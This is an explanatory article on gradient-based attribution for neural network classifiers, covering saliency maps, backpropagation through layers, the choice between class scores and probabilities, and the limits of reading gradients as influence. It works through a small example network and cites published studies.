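# Gradient-based attribution of neural network inputs and its relation to deconvolution

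## Class scores, layers and backpropagation

Gradient-based attribution methods estimate how much each part of an input mattered to a neural network's output. They use derivatives, which measure how fast the output changes when one input value, such as the brightness of a pixel, changes very slightly. Their best-known product is the saliency map, an image showing the size of the derivative at each pixel. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) computed saliency maps for a large image classifier. In the same year, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus described the deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, which projects the activity of a unit inside a network back onto the image. Simonyan and colleagues compared the two procedures layer by layer and found that their arithmetic differs at only one kind of layer. To follow that comparison, readers need to know what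 the layers are and how a derivative is passed through them.

An attribution assigns one number to each input feature. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) describe the user's question as "which features mattered, and by how much?" They treat this as narrower than explanation in general, which can also use similar examples or rules. They also distinguish it from causal analysis, which examines how the prediction would change if someone intervened on a feature. Gradient methods support causal conclusions only under assumptions about how the data arose, and users rarely state those assumptions. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) contrasts feature attribution, which is used to find the responsible parts of one input, with data attribution, which is used to find influential training examples.

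The word "mattered" can refer to at least two quantities. Sensitivity is how fast the score changes when a feature changes by a very small amount. Contribution is how much of the score is due to the feature's present value, compared with some stated alternative value. Methods that make such choices differently can give different explanations of the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

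### From an image to class scores

A digital image is a grid of numbers. In an 8-bit greyscale image, each pixel holds a value from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and a colour image has three such grids, for red, green and blue (Birchfield, 2026, *Introduction to Computer Vision*). Reading the values in a fixed order turns the image into a vector, a list x = (x1, x2, ...). A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels becomes a list of 150,528 numbers. Reversing the process turns a list of that length back into an image, which is how a list of derivatives becomes a map.

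A neural network passes the vector through a series of layers. In a fully connected layer every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs plus a constant, the bias. With the weights collected in a matrix W, one row per output, and the biases in a vector b, the whole layer is

z = Wx + b.

Training sets the values of W and b.

A convolutional layer is also a matrix multiplication, although software normally computes it more efficiently. The layer slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across the image. At each position it multiplies the kernel's weights by the pixels underneath and adds up the products. Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, write out the matrix for a 3-by-3 kernel on a 4-by-4 image. The kernel fits in four positions, so the layer turns 16 numbers into 4, and the matrix, which they call C, has 4 rows and 16 columns. Each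 row contains the same nine kernel weights, shifted to match the kernel's position, and seven zeros. Reusing the weights greatly reduces the number of parameters. Birchfield notes that a 3-by-3 kernel on a single-channel image needs nine weights whatever the size of the image, while one fully connected unit needs 256 for a 16-by-16 image.

After the weighted sums comes a simple non-linear step. The most common choice in the networks discussed here is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero:

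ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

A ReLU unit is active when its weighted sum is positive. Without the ReLU, extra layers would add nothing, because multiplying by one matrix and then another is the same as multiplying once by their product. Birchfield illustrates this with a toy problem in which one class of points forms a disc and the other a ring around it. The best straight line he found classified 74.2% of the points correctly, while a network with four hidden ReLU units classified all of them correctly.

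Many image classifiers also use max pooling, which divides a layer's output into small regions and keeps the largest value in each. A region holding 1, 4, 2 and 0 becomes 4. Pooling shrinks the layer's output, and the result stays the same if the 4 moves elsewhere in the region.

A typical convolutional network applies several rounds of convolution, ReLU and pooling, followed by fully connected layers. The network that Simonyan and colleagues studied had five convolutional layers and 1,000 outputs, one for each category in the ImageNet challenge. Each output is a class score, also called a logit, and can be positive or negative. The network predicts the class with the highest score.

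### A network small enough to work by hand

The following network has two inputs, three hidden ReLU units and two classes, A and B. It has no biases and no pooling. The input is x = (2, 1).

| Hidden unit | Weighted sum | Value at x = (2, 1) | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | x1 - x2 | 1 | 1 |
| h2 | x2 | 1 | 1 |
| h3 | x2 - x1 | -1 | 0 |

The class scores are weighted sums of the hidden units:

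S_A = 2h1 - h2 + 3h3 = 2 - 1 + 0 = 1

S_B = 2h1 - 3h2 + 3h3 = 2 - 3 + 0 = -1

So h = (1, 1, 0), and the network predicts class A. This calculation, from input to scores, is the forward pass. It also records which ReLU units were active. This record is called the forward mask, and here it is (1, 1, 0). Units h1 and h3 respond to the same difference in opposite directions, so they are never active together. At this input h3 is off, although it has the largest weight in both scores.

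To turn scores into probabilities, classifiers apply the softmax function. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total:

P_c = exp(S_c) / (sum of exp(S_k) over all classes k).

In the example P_A = e / (e + 1/e), or about 0.88, and P_B is about 0.12.

An attribution method can differentiate either a class's score or its probability. Simonyan and colleagues used the score. They explained why when describing a related technique, which generates an image to maximise a class's score. They reasoned that a procedure maximising the probability could raise it merely by lowering the scores of other classes. They also tried maximising the probability, and the images were less distinct.

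Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, generally prefer the probability. They argue that adding the same quantity to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, even when that quantity varies with the input, so two networks can give identical probabilities but have very different score gradients. In the example network, both scores contain 2h1 + 3h3, and their difference, S_A - S_B = 2h2, depends only on x2. Changing x1 therefore changes both scores by the same amount and never alters the probabilities. A map built from the probability would leave x1 blank, unlike a map built from either score at this input.

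However, Lerma and Lucas point out that the gradient of a probability tends to vanish when the output is close to saturation, and they acknowledge that methods prone to this may work better with scores. A plain gradient at a single input has this problem when the prediction is confident. This is a good practical reason to differentiate the class score, which Sarpong and Commey also define as the function to be attributed. The drawback is that part of the result may apply equally to all classes and so not help explain why the network chose one over the others.

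### The chain rule, run backwards

The partial derivative ∂S/∂x1 is the rate at which S changes as x1 changes while the other inputs stay fixed. The gradient of S with respect to x is the list of its partial derivatives, one per input.

In a layered network, an input affects the score only through intermediate values, and the chain rule gives the derivative of the score with respect to that input. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) explain that a small change in x, multiplied by ∂y/∂x, gives the change in y, and multiplying that by ∂z/∂y gives the change in z. The derivatives along a path therefore multiply. If several paths lead from an input to the output, their products add, and the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the rule in this general form.

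Applied to one layer z = Wx + b, the rule produces a transposed matrix. Input x_j feeds every unit z_i, with weight W_ij, so

∂S/∂x_j = W_1j ∂S/∂z_1 + W_2j ∂S/∂z_2 + ...

In the forward pass each output takes a sum along a row of W. Here each input takes a sum down a column. Swapping the rows and columns of W gives its transpose, written Wᵀ, and the whole set of equations becomes

(gradient with respect to x) = Wᵀ (gradient with respect to z).

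The bias has dropped out, since adding a constant does not change a rate of change.

For the convolution above, the backward step multiplies by Cᵀ and turns 4 numbers into 16. The kernel covers a corner pixel in only one of its four positions, so that pixel receives one term. It covers each of the four central pixels in every position, so each receives four terms. This operation is called transposed convolution or, in some of the literature, "deconvolution". Dumoulin and Visin advise against the second name. In mathematics, a deconvolution inverts a convolution and would recover the original input, whereas multiplying by Cᵀ guarantees only that the output has the original input's shape.

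The derivative of a ReLU is 1 where the weighted sum was positive and 0 where it was negative. (At exactly zero the derivative doesn't exist, and Simonyan and colleagues use 0.) Going backwards, a ReLU layer passes the signal through active units unchanged and blocks it at inactive ones. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) writes this as multiplication by a diagonal matrix D. The diagonal of D is the forward mask, with ones for the active units and zeros for the rest.

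Max pooling needs a similar record. Only the largest value in a region affected the output, so the backward step sends the region's whole signal to the position that held the maximum and zero to the others. In the region holding 1, 4, 2 and 0, the position of the 4 receives the whole signal. The recorded positions are called pooling switches.

Backpropagation applies these steps one after another, starting at the output. For a network with one hidden layer, where W holds the weights into the hidden units and V the weights from them to the class scores, the gradient of class c's score is

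∇S_c = Wᵀ D Vᵀ e_c,

where e_c is a list with 1 in the place of class c and 0 elsewhere. The formula runs from right to left. In the example network Vᵀ turns a list of two numbers, one per class, into three, one per hidden unit. D removes the entry for h3, and Wᵀ turns what remains into two numbers, one per input. A deeper network adds another transposed matrix and another mask for each further layer. The numbers travelling down at any stage are the backward signal. In ordinary backpropagation they are true derivatives, but a procedure that alters one of the steps still produces a backward signal, which need no longer be the gradient of the score.

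### Gradients for weights and gradients for inputs

Backpropagation became widely known as a way to train networks. LeCun and colleagues credit several groups with discovering it independently in the 1970s and 1980s. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) wrote in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* that its ability to create useful new features distinguished it from simpler learning procedures.

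Training differentiates an error with respect to the weights. For an image with a known label, the usual error measure is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Lerma and Lucas derive the signal that starts the backward pass. At each class score, this signal is the predicted probability minus the target, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The derivative for any weight into a unit is the signal at that unit multiplied by the input that the weight multiplies. The training algorithm averages these derivatives over a batch of examples and moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

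Attribution differentiates a class score with respect to the input, with the weights fixed at their trained values. The backward pass starts with 1 at the chosen class and 0 at the others, so it needs no correct label, and a user can run it for any class, including one that the network ranked low. It then multiplies the gradient at the first layer's units by the transpose of that layer's weights to get the gradient at the pixels. Training can skip this last step because it does not update the input image.

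The training algorithm computes a weight gradient from the network's errors over a batch of images and discards it after the update. An input gradient is computed for one image and one class, and has one entry for each value in the image. Simonyan and colleagues obtain all of these entries in a single backward pass. Estimating them by changing one value at a time and rerunning the network would take 150,528 extra forward passes for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels.

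## The gradient as a local linear model of the class score

A linear classifier is a network without hidden layers. It computes each class score directly from the input as a weighted sum,

S_c(x) = w1x1 + w2x2 + ... + b,

and its weights are its explanation. Raising x1 by one unit changes the score by w1, whatever the values of the other inputs and however far x1 has already moved. If the inputs share a scale, as pixels do, those with the largest weights in absolute value have the most influence. The gradient of the score is simply the list of weights, so it is the same for every image.

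In a deep network the effect of one pixel depends on the others, and no single list of weights describes the network everywhere. Simonyan and colleagues carried the idea over by replacing the network, near one chosen image, with a linear classifier that imitates it. They used the first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point by its value and its slope at that point. For an image x0,

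S_c(x) ≈ S_c(x0) + ∇S_c(x0) · (x - x0),

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. Collecting the constants gives S_c(x) ≈ w · x + b, with w equal to the gradient at x0. The gradient now stands where the weights of a linear classifier stood. Simonyan and colleagues wanted to rank the pixels of x0 by their influence on the score, and they ranked them by the size of the entries of w.

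They also interpreted the pixels with the largest derivatives as those that need the least change to affect the score the most. This interpretation concerns sensitivity and follows from the definition of a derivative. The next section covers the separate question of whether a sensitive pixel also contributed much to the score.

Simonyan and colleagues noted that *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, by Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (preprint 2009, journal version 2010), had used a similar technique. That paper explained a two-class prediction by the gradient of the positive class's probability at the input in question. The sign of each entry in the gradient shows whether raising that feature would raise or lower the probability. In the paper's largest test, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues trained a Gaussian process classifier, a probabilistic model that is not a neural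 network, to predict whether chemicals cause mutations. They trained it on 2,000 compounds, each described by counts of 142 molecular substructures, and computed gradients for 4,512 others. Chemists already knew that ten of the substructures cause mutations and five counteract them. Across the test compounds, the five that counteract mutations all had negative gradients, and nine of the ten that cause them had positive gradients. Very few compounds contained the tenth.

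The same experiment showed why it can be useful to explain each prediction separately. Epoxides, one of the ten harmful substructures, had gradients just below zero in almost all steroids but positive gradients in almost all the other compounds that contained them. Toxicologists had reported in 1983 that steroids are immune to the harmful effect of epoxides. A single list of weights for all compounds would have hidden this exception. However, the conditions were more favourable than they are for images, because each feature had a meaning of its own, unlike a pixel, and chemists could check the signs of the gradients.

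Baehrens and colleagues also took small images of handwritten twos and eights and changed each one in equal steps along its gradient, without recomputing the gradient between steps. Some twos gained the missing strokes and became eights, but other digits never reached the opposite class. A linear model can fail this way far from the point where it was fitted.

### Where the linear model is exact

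For a smooth curved function, the error of the Taylor approximation grows gradually with distance. In a ReLU network, the score is exactly linear and the gradient is constant as long as no unit switches on or off. The forward mask then stays the same, and so does the matrix D in the formula ∇S_c = WᵀDVᵀe_c, so the network only multiplies the input by fixed matrices and adds constants. In a network with max pooling, the pooling switches must stay the same too. The space of possible inputs therefore divides into regions with flat boundaries, each with its own linear model.

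In the example network, crossing the line x1 = x2 turns one of h1 and h3 on and the other off, and crossing the line x2 = 0 turns h2 on or off. These two lines divide the plane into four regions.

| Region | Forward mask | S_A | Gradient of S_A |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 > x2 and x2 > 0 | (1, 1, 0) | 2x1 - 3x2 | (2, -3) |
| x1 < x2 and x2 > 0 | (0, 1, 1) | -3x1 + 2x2 | (-3, 2) |
| x1 > x2 and x2 < 0 | (1, 0, 0) | 2x1 - 2x2 | (2, -2) |
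| x1 < x2 and x2 < 0 | (0, 0, 1) | -3x1 + 3x2 | (-3, 3) |

The input x = (2, 1) lies in the region of the first row, so the gradient there is (2, -3). If x2 rises from 1 to 3, the linear model predicts a score of 2 × 2 - 3 × 3 = -5, but the true score at (2, 3) is 0. The score falls by 3 per unit, as predicted, until it reaches -2 at x2 = 2. There h1 switches off and h3 switches on, both entries of the gradient change sign, and the score starts to rise by 2 per unit.

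So the gradient at (2, 1) shows that raising x2 slightly would lower the score for class A, but not that a high x2 lowers the score in general. The linear model is exact within about 0.71 of (2, 1), which is the distance to the nearest boundary. The gradient does not indicate this distance, because it would also be (2, -3) at a point just inside the boundary.

### From derivatives to a saliency map

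To make a saliency map, Simonyan and colleagues chose a class, usually the one with the highest score, and ran a single backward pass from that class's score to the pixels. For a colour image this gives three derivatives per pixel, one for each colour channel. They took absolute values and kept the largest, so a pixel with derivatives 0.2, -0.5 and 0.1 gets the value 0.5. They repeated this for ten cropped and mirrored versions of the image, as they did when classifying it, and averaged the ten maps.

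The absolute value removes the signs, which Baehrens and colleagues kept. In the example, the map for class A at (2, 1) is (2, 3), so x2 is the brighter "pixel" even though raising it lowers the score. A bright spot in a saliency map can therefore mark evidence for the class or against it.

Simonyan and colleagues tested their maps in the localisation task of the 2013 ImageNet challenge (ILSVRC-2013), which asks for a box around the object. Their network was trained only on image labels, without boxes. They expected the map to mark only the most distinctive part of an object, perhaps a face, so they used it as a starting point for a colour segmentation algorithm. They took examples of the object's colours from the brightest 5% of the map and examples of the background's colours from the darkest 30%. The algorithm then divided the image into object and background, and they drew the box around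 the largest connected region labelled as object. They did this for each of the network's five top-ranked classes.

The method had a top-5 error of 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winning entry, which learned from bounding boxes. The authors' 2012 entry, a fully supervised system of an older kind, had scored 50.0% on the same dataset. These results are good evidence that large derivatives tend to fall on or near the object. They don't measure the quality of the maps alone, because the error also depends on the segmentation algorithm, and the comparison with 2012 also reflects the change to a deep network.

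An accurate explanation of a network's decision may also fail to locate the object. Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, fine-tuned a standard network on photographs of waterbirds at the waterfront and landbirds on land. Its accuracy was 98% on such images but 41% when the backgrounds no longer matched the birds. An accurate explanation of this network would give the background considerable weight, so it would do badly in a localisation test.

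### Scores, probabilities and rival classes

The discussion so far has differentiated the class score rather than the class probability. Simonyan and colleagues avoided the probability since it can rise merely because other scores fall. This reason came from their work on generating images, in which they started with a blank image and repeatedly changed it to increase S_c minus a penalty on large pixel values. The precaution is sensible in a search that moves far from its starting point, but it is less clear that a map of one existing image should assign no importance to a pixel whose effect is to lower other classes' scores.

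The difference between the two choices follows from the softmax. Taking the logarithm of the probability gives

log P_c = S_c - log(exp(S_1) + exp(S_2) + ...).

Differentiating the last term produces each class's gradient multiplied by that class's probability, so

∇log P_c = ∇S_c - (P_1∇S_1 + P_2∇S_2 + ...).

The gradient of P_c itself is P_c times this. Since the probabilities add up to 1, it can also take the form

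∇P_c = P_c × (sum over the other classes k of P_k(∇S_c - ∇S_k)).

The gradient of a class probability is thus a weighted sum of the differences between the chosen class's score gradient and that of each other class, with more probable classes weighted more heavily. In the example, ∇S_A is (2, -3) and ∇S_B is (2, -5). Multiplying their difference, (0, 2), by P_A × P_B, about 0.105, gives ∇P_A = (0, 0.21). ∇S_A and ∇P_A have opposite signs for x2. Raising x2 lowers the score of A, but it lowers the score of B faster, so the probability of A rises.

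Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, derived the same formula for the maps of Grad-CAM, a method that produces a coarse heatmap by weighting each channel of a late convolutional layer by the average gradient of the output with respect to that channel. In one of Cai's examples, a photograph of a tiger cat and a boxer dog, the map for "tiger cat" made from the class score also highlighted the dog. Using the probability instead subtracted the map for "boxer", which removed the highlighting on the dog.

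Wang and Wang, in *Why Not Other Classes?*, proposed explaining a class c by the gradient of its score minus a weighted average of the other classes' score gradients, with each weighted by its share of the probability not assigned to c. This weighted difference points in the same direction as ∇P_c, the gradient of the class probability, because multiplying it by P_c(1 - P_c) gives ∇P_c. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the experiments. They tested nine networks by changing the pixels of ImageNet images by at most 0.003, on a scale from 0 to 1, following the signs of either the class-score gradient or the weighted difference. Following the class-score gradient raised the class score, and following the weighted difference raised the probability and the accuracy.

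As expected, each gradient is good at changing the quantity it is a gradient of. Eriksson and colleagues' other experiment is more relevant to explanation. They took a classifier of bird species and images on which the second-ranked species had a probability above 0.1. Using Grad-CAM, they kept the regions marked as favouring the runner-up and blurred the rest. Before blurring, the runner-up's average share of the top two species' combined probability was 0.288. It rose to 0.461 with maps made from the class score and to 0.759 with maps made from the weighted difference, so the contrastive maps were much better at finding what separated two similar birds.

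### One classifier, many gradients

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, had already made Lerma and Lucas's point about adding the same quantity to every score. If that quantity is a function g(x) of the input, each exp(S_k) in the softmax is multiplied by exp(g), and this common factor cancels. But the gradient of each class score changes from ∇S_k to ∇S_k + ∇g, which can be arbitrary because g is arbitrary.

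In the example network, subtracting the part that the scores share, 2h1 + 3h3, leaves S_A = -h2 and S_B = -3h2, and the gradient of S_A at (2, 1) becomes (0, -1). Adding 10x1 to both original scores instead makes it (12, -3). All three networks give identical probabilities for every input. Yet judged by the size of the gradient, x1 is less influential than x2 in the original network, has no influence after the subtraction, and is much more influential than x2 after the addition. Srinivas and Fleuret concluded that the gradients of individual class scores are "meaningless on their own".

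Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, made such a change to VGG19, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. They summed the activations across all channels at the top-left position of the last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10, and added the result to every class score. They then made Grad-CAM maps for images containing a soccer ball, a maze and a dog. Maps computed from the altered network's class score highlighted the top-left corner every time, while maps computed from the probability were the same as before. Further training would not undo the change, because the added term has no effect on the error. Lerma and Lucas pointed out that anyone able to edit a shared model could make its explanations misleading in this way, and that users would struggle to notice because the outputs stay the same.

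One reply to this argument is that the altered networks compute different class scores, so their class-score gradients should differ. Sarpong and Commey list the gradient among the methods that satisfy "implementation invariance", which requires equal attributions for models that compute the same function, and they take the function to be the class score. The three versions of the example network compute different functions by that standard, but the same function if only probabilities count. The disagreement is therefore about whether to explain the scores or the probabilities. Most users want to know why the network chose a class, which depends only on differences between scores, so the objection holds for them.

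It is harder to say how much this matters in practice. Lerma and Lucas built their altered network by hand and did not show that ordinary training produces anything so extreme, but the classification error does nothing to prevent it. Setpal and Liu found the same freedom in HiResCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM whose map for a class adds up to that class's score. Adding the same arbitrary map to every class's map leaves the predictions unchanged. They removed the ambiguity by subtracting one class's map from another's, which cancels the arbitrary part, and proved that these differences are enough to calculate the probabilities. For plain gradients, the corresponding quantity in the example is ∇S_A - ∇S_B = (0, 2), which is the same for all three versions of the network.

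### Why class-score gradients have structure

If class-score gradients can be anything, it is odd that they so often outline the object. Srinivas and Fleuret suggested an explanation. Suppose that exp(S_k(x)) is proportional to the probability density of encountering image x together with label k. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of label k for a known image x, and the result is exactly the softmax. Any classifier with a softmax can therefore double as a model of which images are likely, although nobody trained it to be one. Srinivas and Fleuret call this the implicit density model. Within it,

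∇S_k(x) = ∇log p(x | k),

because the constants that turn scores into proper densities do not depend on x. The class-score gradient becomes the direction in which the image would look more typical of class k.

The logarithm of the joint density is log p(k | x) + log p(x), so the class-score gradient is the sum of the gradient of the class's log-probability and ∇log p(x), which concerns how likely the image is regardless of its class. Training on labels constrains only p(k | x), and adding the function g to every score changes only p(x). In the example, the gradient (2, -3) splits into (0, 0.24) for the class and (2, -3.24) for the image, so nearly all of it comes from the part that does not affect the choice between A and B.

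Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesized that gradients look meaningful to the extent that the implicit density model resembles the true distribution of images. To test this, they trained four versions of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. The first was an ordinary baseline. The second used score matching, a training penalty that pulls the gradient of the model's log-density towards the gradient of the data's log-density. The third used an objective designed to do the opposite, and the fourth used a simple penalty on large gradients. They then started from random inputs, followed each network's gradient to generate images of a given class, and used a separately trained classifier to identify them.

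| Version | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | Generated images identified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Opposite of score matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Penalty on large gradients | 76.60% | 80.07% |

Srinivas and Fleuret next replaced the pixels with the smallest gradients by the image's average value and measured how much accuracy remained. If a gradient map correctly identifies unimportant pixels, accuracy should stay high. The versions trained with score matching and with the gradient penalty did best, and the version trained in the opposite direction did worst. Those two versions might have been more tolerant of damaged images, so they ran the test again, using each version's gradients to choose pixels but always measuring the baseline's accuracy. The gradients from score matching and the gradient penalty still did best, and they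 identified the baseline's unimportant pixels better than the baseline's own gradients did.

That result fits the hypothesis well. If a second network's gradients are a better guide to the first network than its own, that is probably because they carry information about the images both networks classify. This is a concern for anyone who uses a saliency map to find the peculiarities of one network.

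The evidence that the hypothesis explains ordinary networks is weaker. The baseline's implicit density model gave noisy images a higher density than real ones, so it was a poor model of images. The gradient penalty, which is not designed to model density, produced more recognisable images than score matching, so smoothness may account for some of the effect. Srinivas and Fleuret left open why ordinary training should align the implicit density model with real images.

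Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) later tested the connection more directly in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*. They obtained independent estimates of ∇log p(x | k) from diffusion models, which are image generators that learn this quantity, and compared them with the gradients of robust classifiers, which are trained to give stable answers under perturbations of the image. The gradients of robust classifiers looked similar to the estimates, but those of ordinary classifiers did not. The similarity grew as they trained for more robustness, up to a point beyond which both similarity and accuracy fell.

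Their explanation starts from the fact that natural images fill only a thin surface within the space of all possible pixel values, so most random changes to an image lead off that surface. A network can ignore such changes without losing accuracy, but it has to respond to some changes along the surface, because these can turn one class into another. Robust training therefore mainly suppresses the response to changes off the surface, so the remaining gradient lies along the surface and looks like part of an image. Srinivas and colleagues proved that, for very small random changes, being insensitive off the surface is equivalent to having a gradient along it. They supported the claim about robust training with experiments but did not prove it.

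They also corrected one point in the earlier account by proving that, for an ideal classifier, the gradient involves only the parts of the image that carry information about the class. A background independent of the label doesn't contribute to the gradient, although it would affect the density of the whole image. This result applies to the gradient of a probability and doesn't remove the ambiguity in the gradient of a class score.

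### Log-probabilities and log-odds

The shift argument does not apply to log-probability gradients. Adding the same function g(x) to every class score adds ∇g to the formula for ∇log P_c and subtracts ∇g times the sum of the class probabilities. That sum is 1, so the two terms cancel and the gradient does not change.

The main drawback of using the log-probability is that its gradient vanishes when the prediction is confident. In the example, ∇log P_A is P_B × (0, 2), or (0, 0.24), and it shrinks towards zero as P_B does. Cai gives an extreme case in which a network assigned the class "axolotl" a probability above 1 - 10⁻¹⁵. The Grad-CAM map made from the class score showed the animal, but the one made from the probability did not. Srinivas and Fleuret add that when the true gradient is this small, random irregularities left by training can easily outweigh it. To keep the map from vanishing,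 Cai differentiates the sum of the class score and the log-probability, but this reintroduces the class score's dependence on g.

Log-probability gradients can still be manipulated in other ways. Srinivas and Fleuret describe adding a tiny, rapid ripple, ε sin(mx), to the network's error. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the error changes by at most 0.001, but its derivative can change by as much as 10. The ripple changes the map completely but, unlike the shift, it also changes the network's output slightly, and it works only if the function is very rough. Any method that relies on the slope at a single point has the same weakness.

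A simpler way to prevent the gradient from vanishing is to differentiate the log-odds, log(P_c / (1 - P_c)). This equals S_c minus the logarithm of the sum of exp(S_k) over the other classes, and its gradient is the weighted difference that Wang and Wang proposed. A function added to all scores still cancels, and high confidence no longer shrinks the gradient. In the example, the gradient is (0, 2), the full difference between the gradients of the two class scores.

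*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this scaling can matter in a related problem. The paper compares gradients with respect to a language model's weights to find the training documents from which the model learned a given fact. The usual training error is a negative log-probability, so its gradient is 1 - p times the gradient of the negative log-odds, where p is the probability of the correct word. Words that the model predicts confidently therefore contribute almost nothing to the gradient, even when they state the fact. In one test, switching to log-odds raised the share of correct documents found from 0.01 to 0.35.

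The gain was large because each document's result combines many words with different values of p. A saliency map for a single input has only one value of p, so the gradients of the probability, the log-probability and the log-odds all point in the same direction. They give the same picture once rescaled for display, as long as the numbers are not too small for the computer to represent. Accordingly, in their comparison of scores and probabilities, Lerma and Lucas saw hardly any difference between Grad-CAM maps made from the probability and from its logarithm. A map's content does change depending on whether it is made from the class score alone or from the class score compared with the scores of other classes.

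The comparison also has a drawback, because it cancels whatever a class has in common with its closest rival. If both are breeds of dog, the map may show the ears and leave out the rest of the dog. Such a map helps explain why the network chose one breed over the other, but it doesn't show where the dog is. This may partly explain why tests disagree about which output to use. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports that the results of gradient methods fluctuate between the two choices, with class scores better at localisation. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), whose method averages gradients along a path of images, reports worse results with class scores in all nine combinations of dataset and classifier. Class-score gradients remain the more common choice, according to *Improving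 Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026), whose own experiments use log-probabilities.

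## When the size of a gradient measures influence

According to Simonyan and colleagues, the brightest pixels in a saliency map are those that need the least change to move the score. Anyone who reads such a map as a ranking of influence also relies on four further assumptions:

- All features share a common scale, so a change of one unit means the same for each.
- The effect of a tiny change is a good guide to the effect of the changes that the reader cares about.
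- It makes sense to judge features one at a time.
- Only the size of an effect matters, so the map can leave out its sign.

The claim about least change is correct for small changes. If a feature has derivative g, moving the score by d takes a change of d/|g| in that feature. In the example network at x = (2, 1), the gradient of S_A is (2, -3), so raising x2 by 1/3 or lowering x1 by 1/2 lowers the score by 1. The formula can fail for larger changes. It implies that lowering x1 by 1.5 would lower the score by 3, but no change in x1 can do that. As x1 falls, the score drops from 1 to -1 at x1 = 1 and then rises.

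### Features on different scales

A derivative is a rate per unit, so it depends on the unit. Suppose x1 is a length and someone starts recording it in a unit twice as long, so its value falls from 2 to 1. If the network's weights on x1 double to compensate, every score stays the same, but the derivative with respect to x1 rises from 2 to 4. Now x1 ranks above x2, whose derivative still has size 3, although the object and the prediction have not changed.

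Gradients are easier to compare across pixels because pixels share a unit, although preprocessing that divides the red, green and blue channels by different numbers also rescales their derivatives. In a table that mixes ages with incomes, raw gradients are not comparable. The usual remedy is to standardise each feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that one unit represents a typical amount of variation in the data. This is sensible if the reader cares about typical variation, but it makes the ranking of features depend on the dataset as well as the network.

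### Saturation

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a network with a single feature for which the derivative is no help:

f(x) = 1 - ReLU(1 - x).

The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the derivative is 0, even though x is the only feature and moving it from 0 to 2 raises the output by 1. This is saturation, where there is already enough evidence that slightly more or less makes no difference. The derivative correctly describes the effect of small changes, but it doesn't help explain why the output is 1 rather than 0.

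Sundararajan and colleagues argue that, in practice, saturation makes gradients highlight irrelevant features. Part of the problem may come from their choice of output, which lies between 0 and 1 and, like a probability, barely changes once the network is confident. Class scores have no upper limit, but ReLU units inside a network can still cause saturation, as the one in f does.

Derivatives can also change too abruptly, so that two almost identical inputs have very different gradients. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) consider the unit ReLU(x - 10) in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*. Its derivative jumps from 0 to 1 as x passes 10, while its output barely changes.

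### Features that act together

Shrikumar and colleagues also describe a saturated network with two inputs, whose output is 1 - ReLU(1 - i1 - i2). At i1 = i2 = 1, both derivatives are zero. Setting either input to 0 leaves the output at 1, so this larger change to a single input doesn't reveal its influence either. Setting both to 0 lowers the output to 0. An image classifier could behave like this when either of two parts of an object is enough for it to recognise the class.

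Methods that cover parts of an image and measure the change in the score have the same problem. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) covered parts of an image with grey squares of several sizes. The resulting map concentrated on the main subject only when the squares were large.

### Evidence for and against a class

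A map can leave out the sign with little loss if it only needs to show where a network responds to changes of any kind, but a map of the evidence behind a classification needs the sign, because images also contain evidence against the predicted class. Ancona and colleagues found that covering some pixels raised the score, and left saliency maps out of their comparison because the absolute value hides which pixels do this.

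Keeping the sign is useful only if the sign is reliable. On Inception V3, a large image classifier, all the gradient-based methods that Ancona and colleagues tested were poor at predicting whether a feature supported or opposed the class. They did much better on smaller networks.

### Sensitivity and contribution

Even when all these assumptions hold, sensitivity and contribution can rank features differently. Ancona and colleagues illustrate this with a linear model of an investor's capital after ten years, C = 1.05x1 + 10x2, where x1 and x2 are the amounts put into two investments. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar earns far more in the second investment. But if the investor put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, multiplying each derivative by its input shows that the first contributed $105,000 of the final $115,000.

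Multiplying each derivative by the feature's value is called gradient times input. In the example network, it gives (2 × 2, -3 × 1) = (4, -3) for S_A, and these values sum to the score of 1. By this measure, x1 is the main support for class A.

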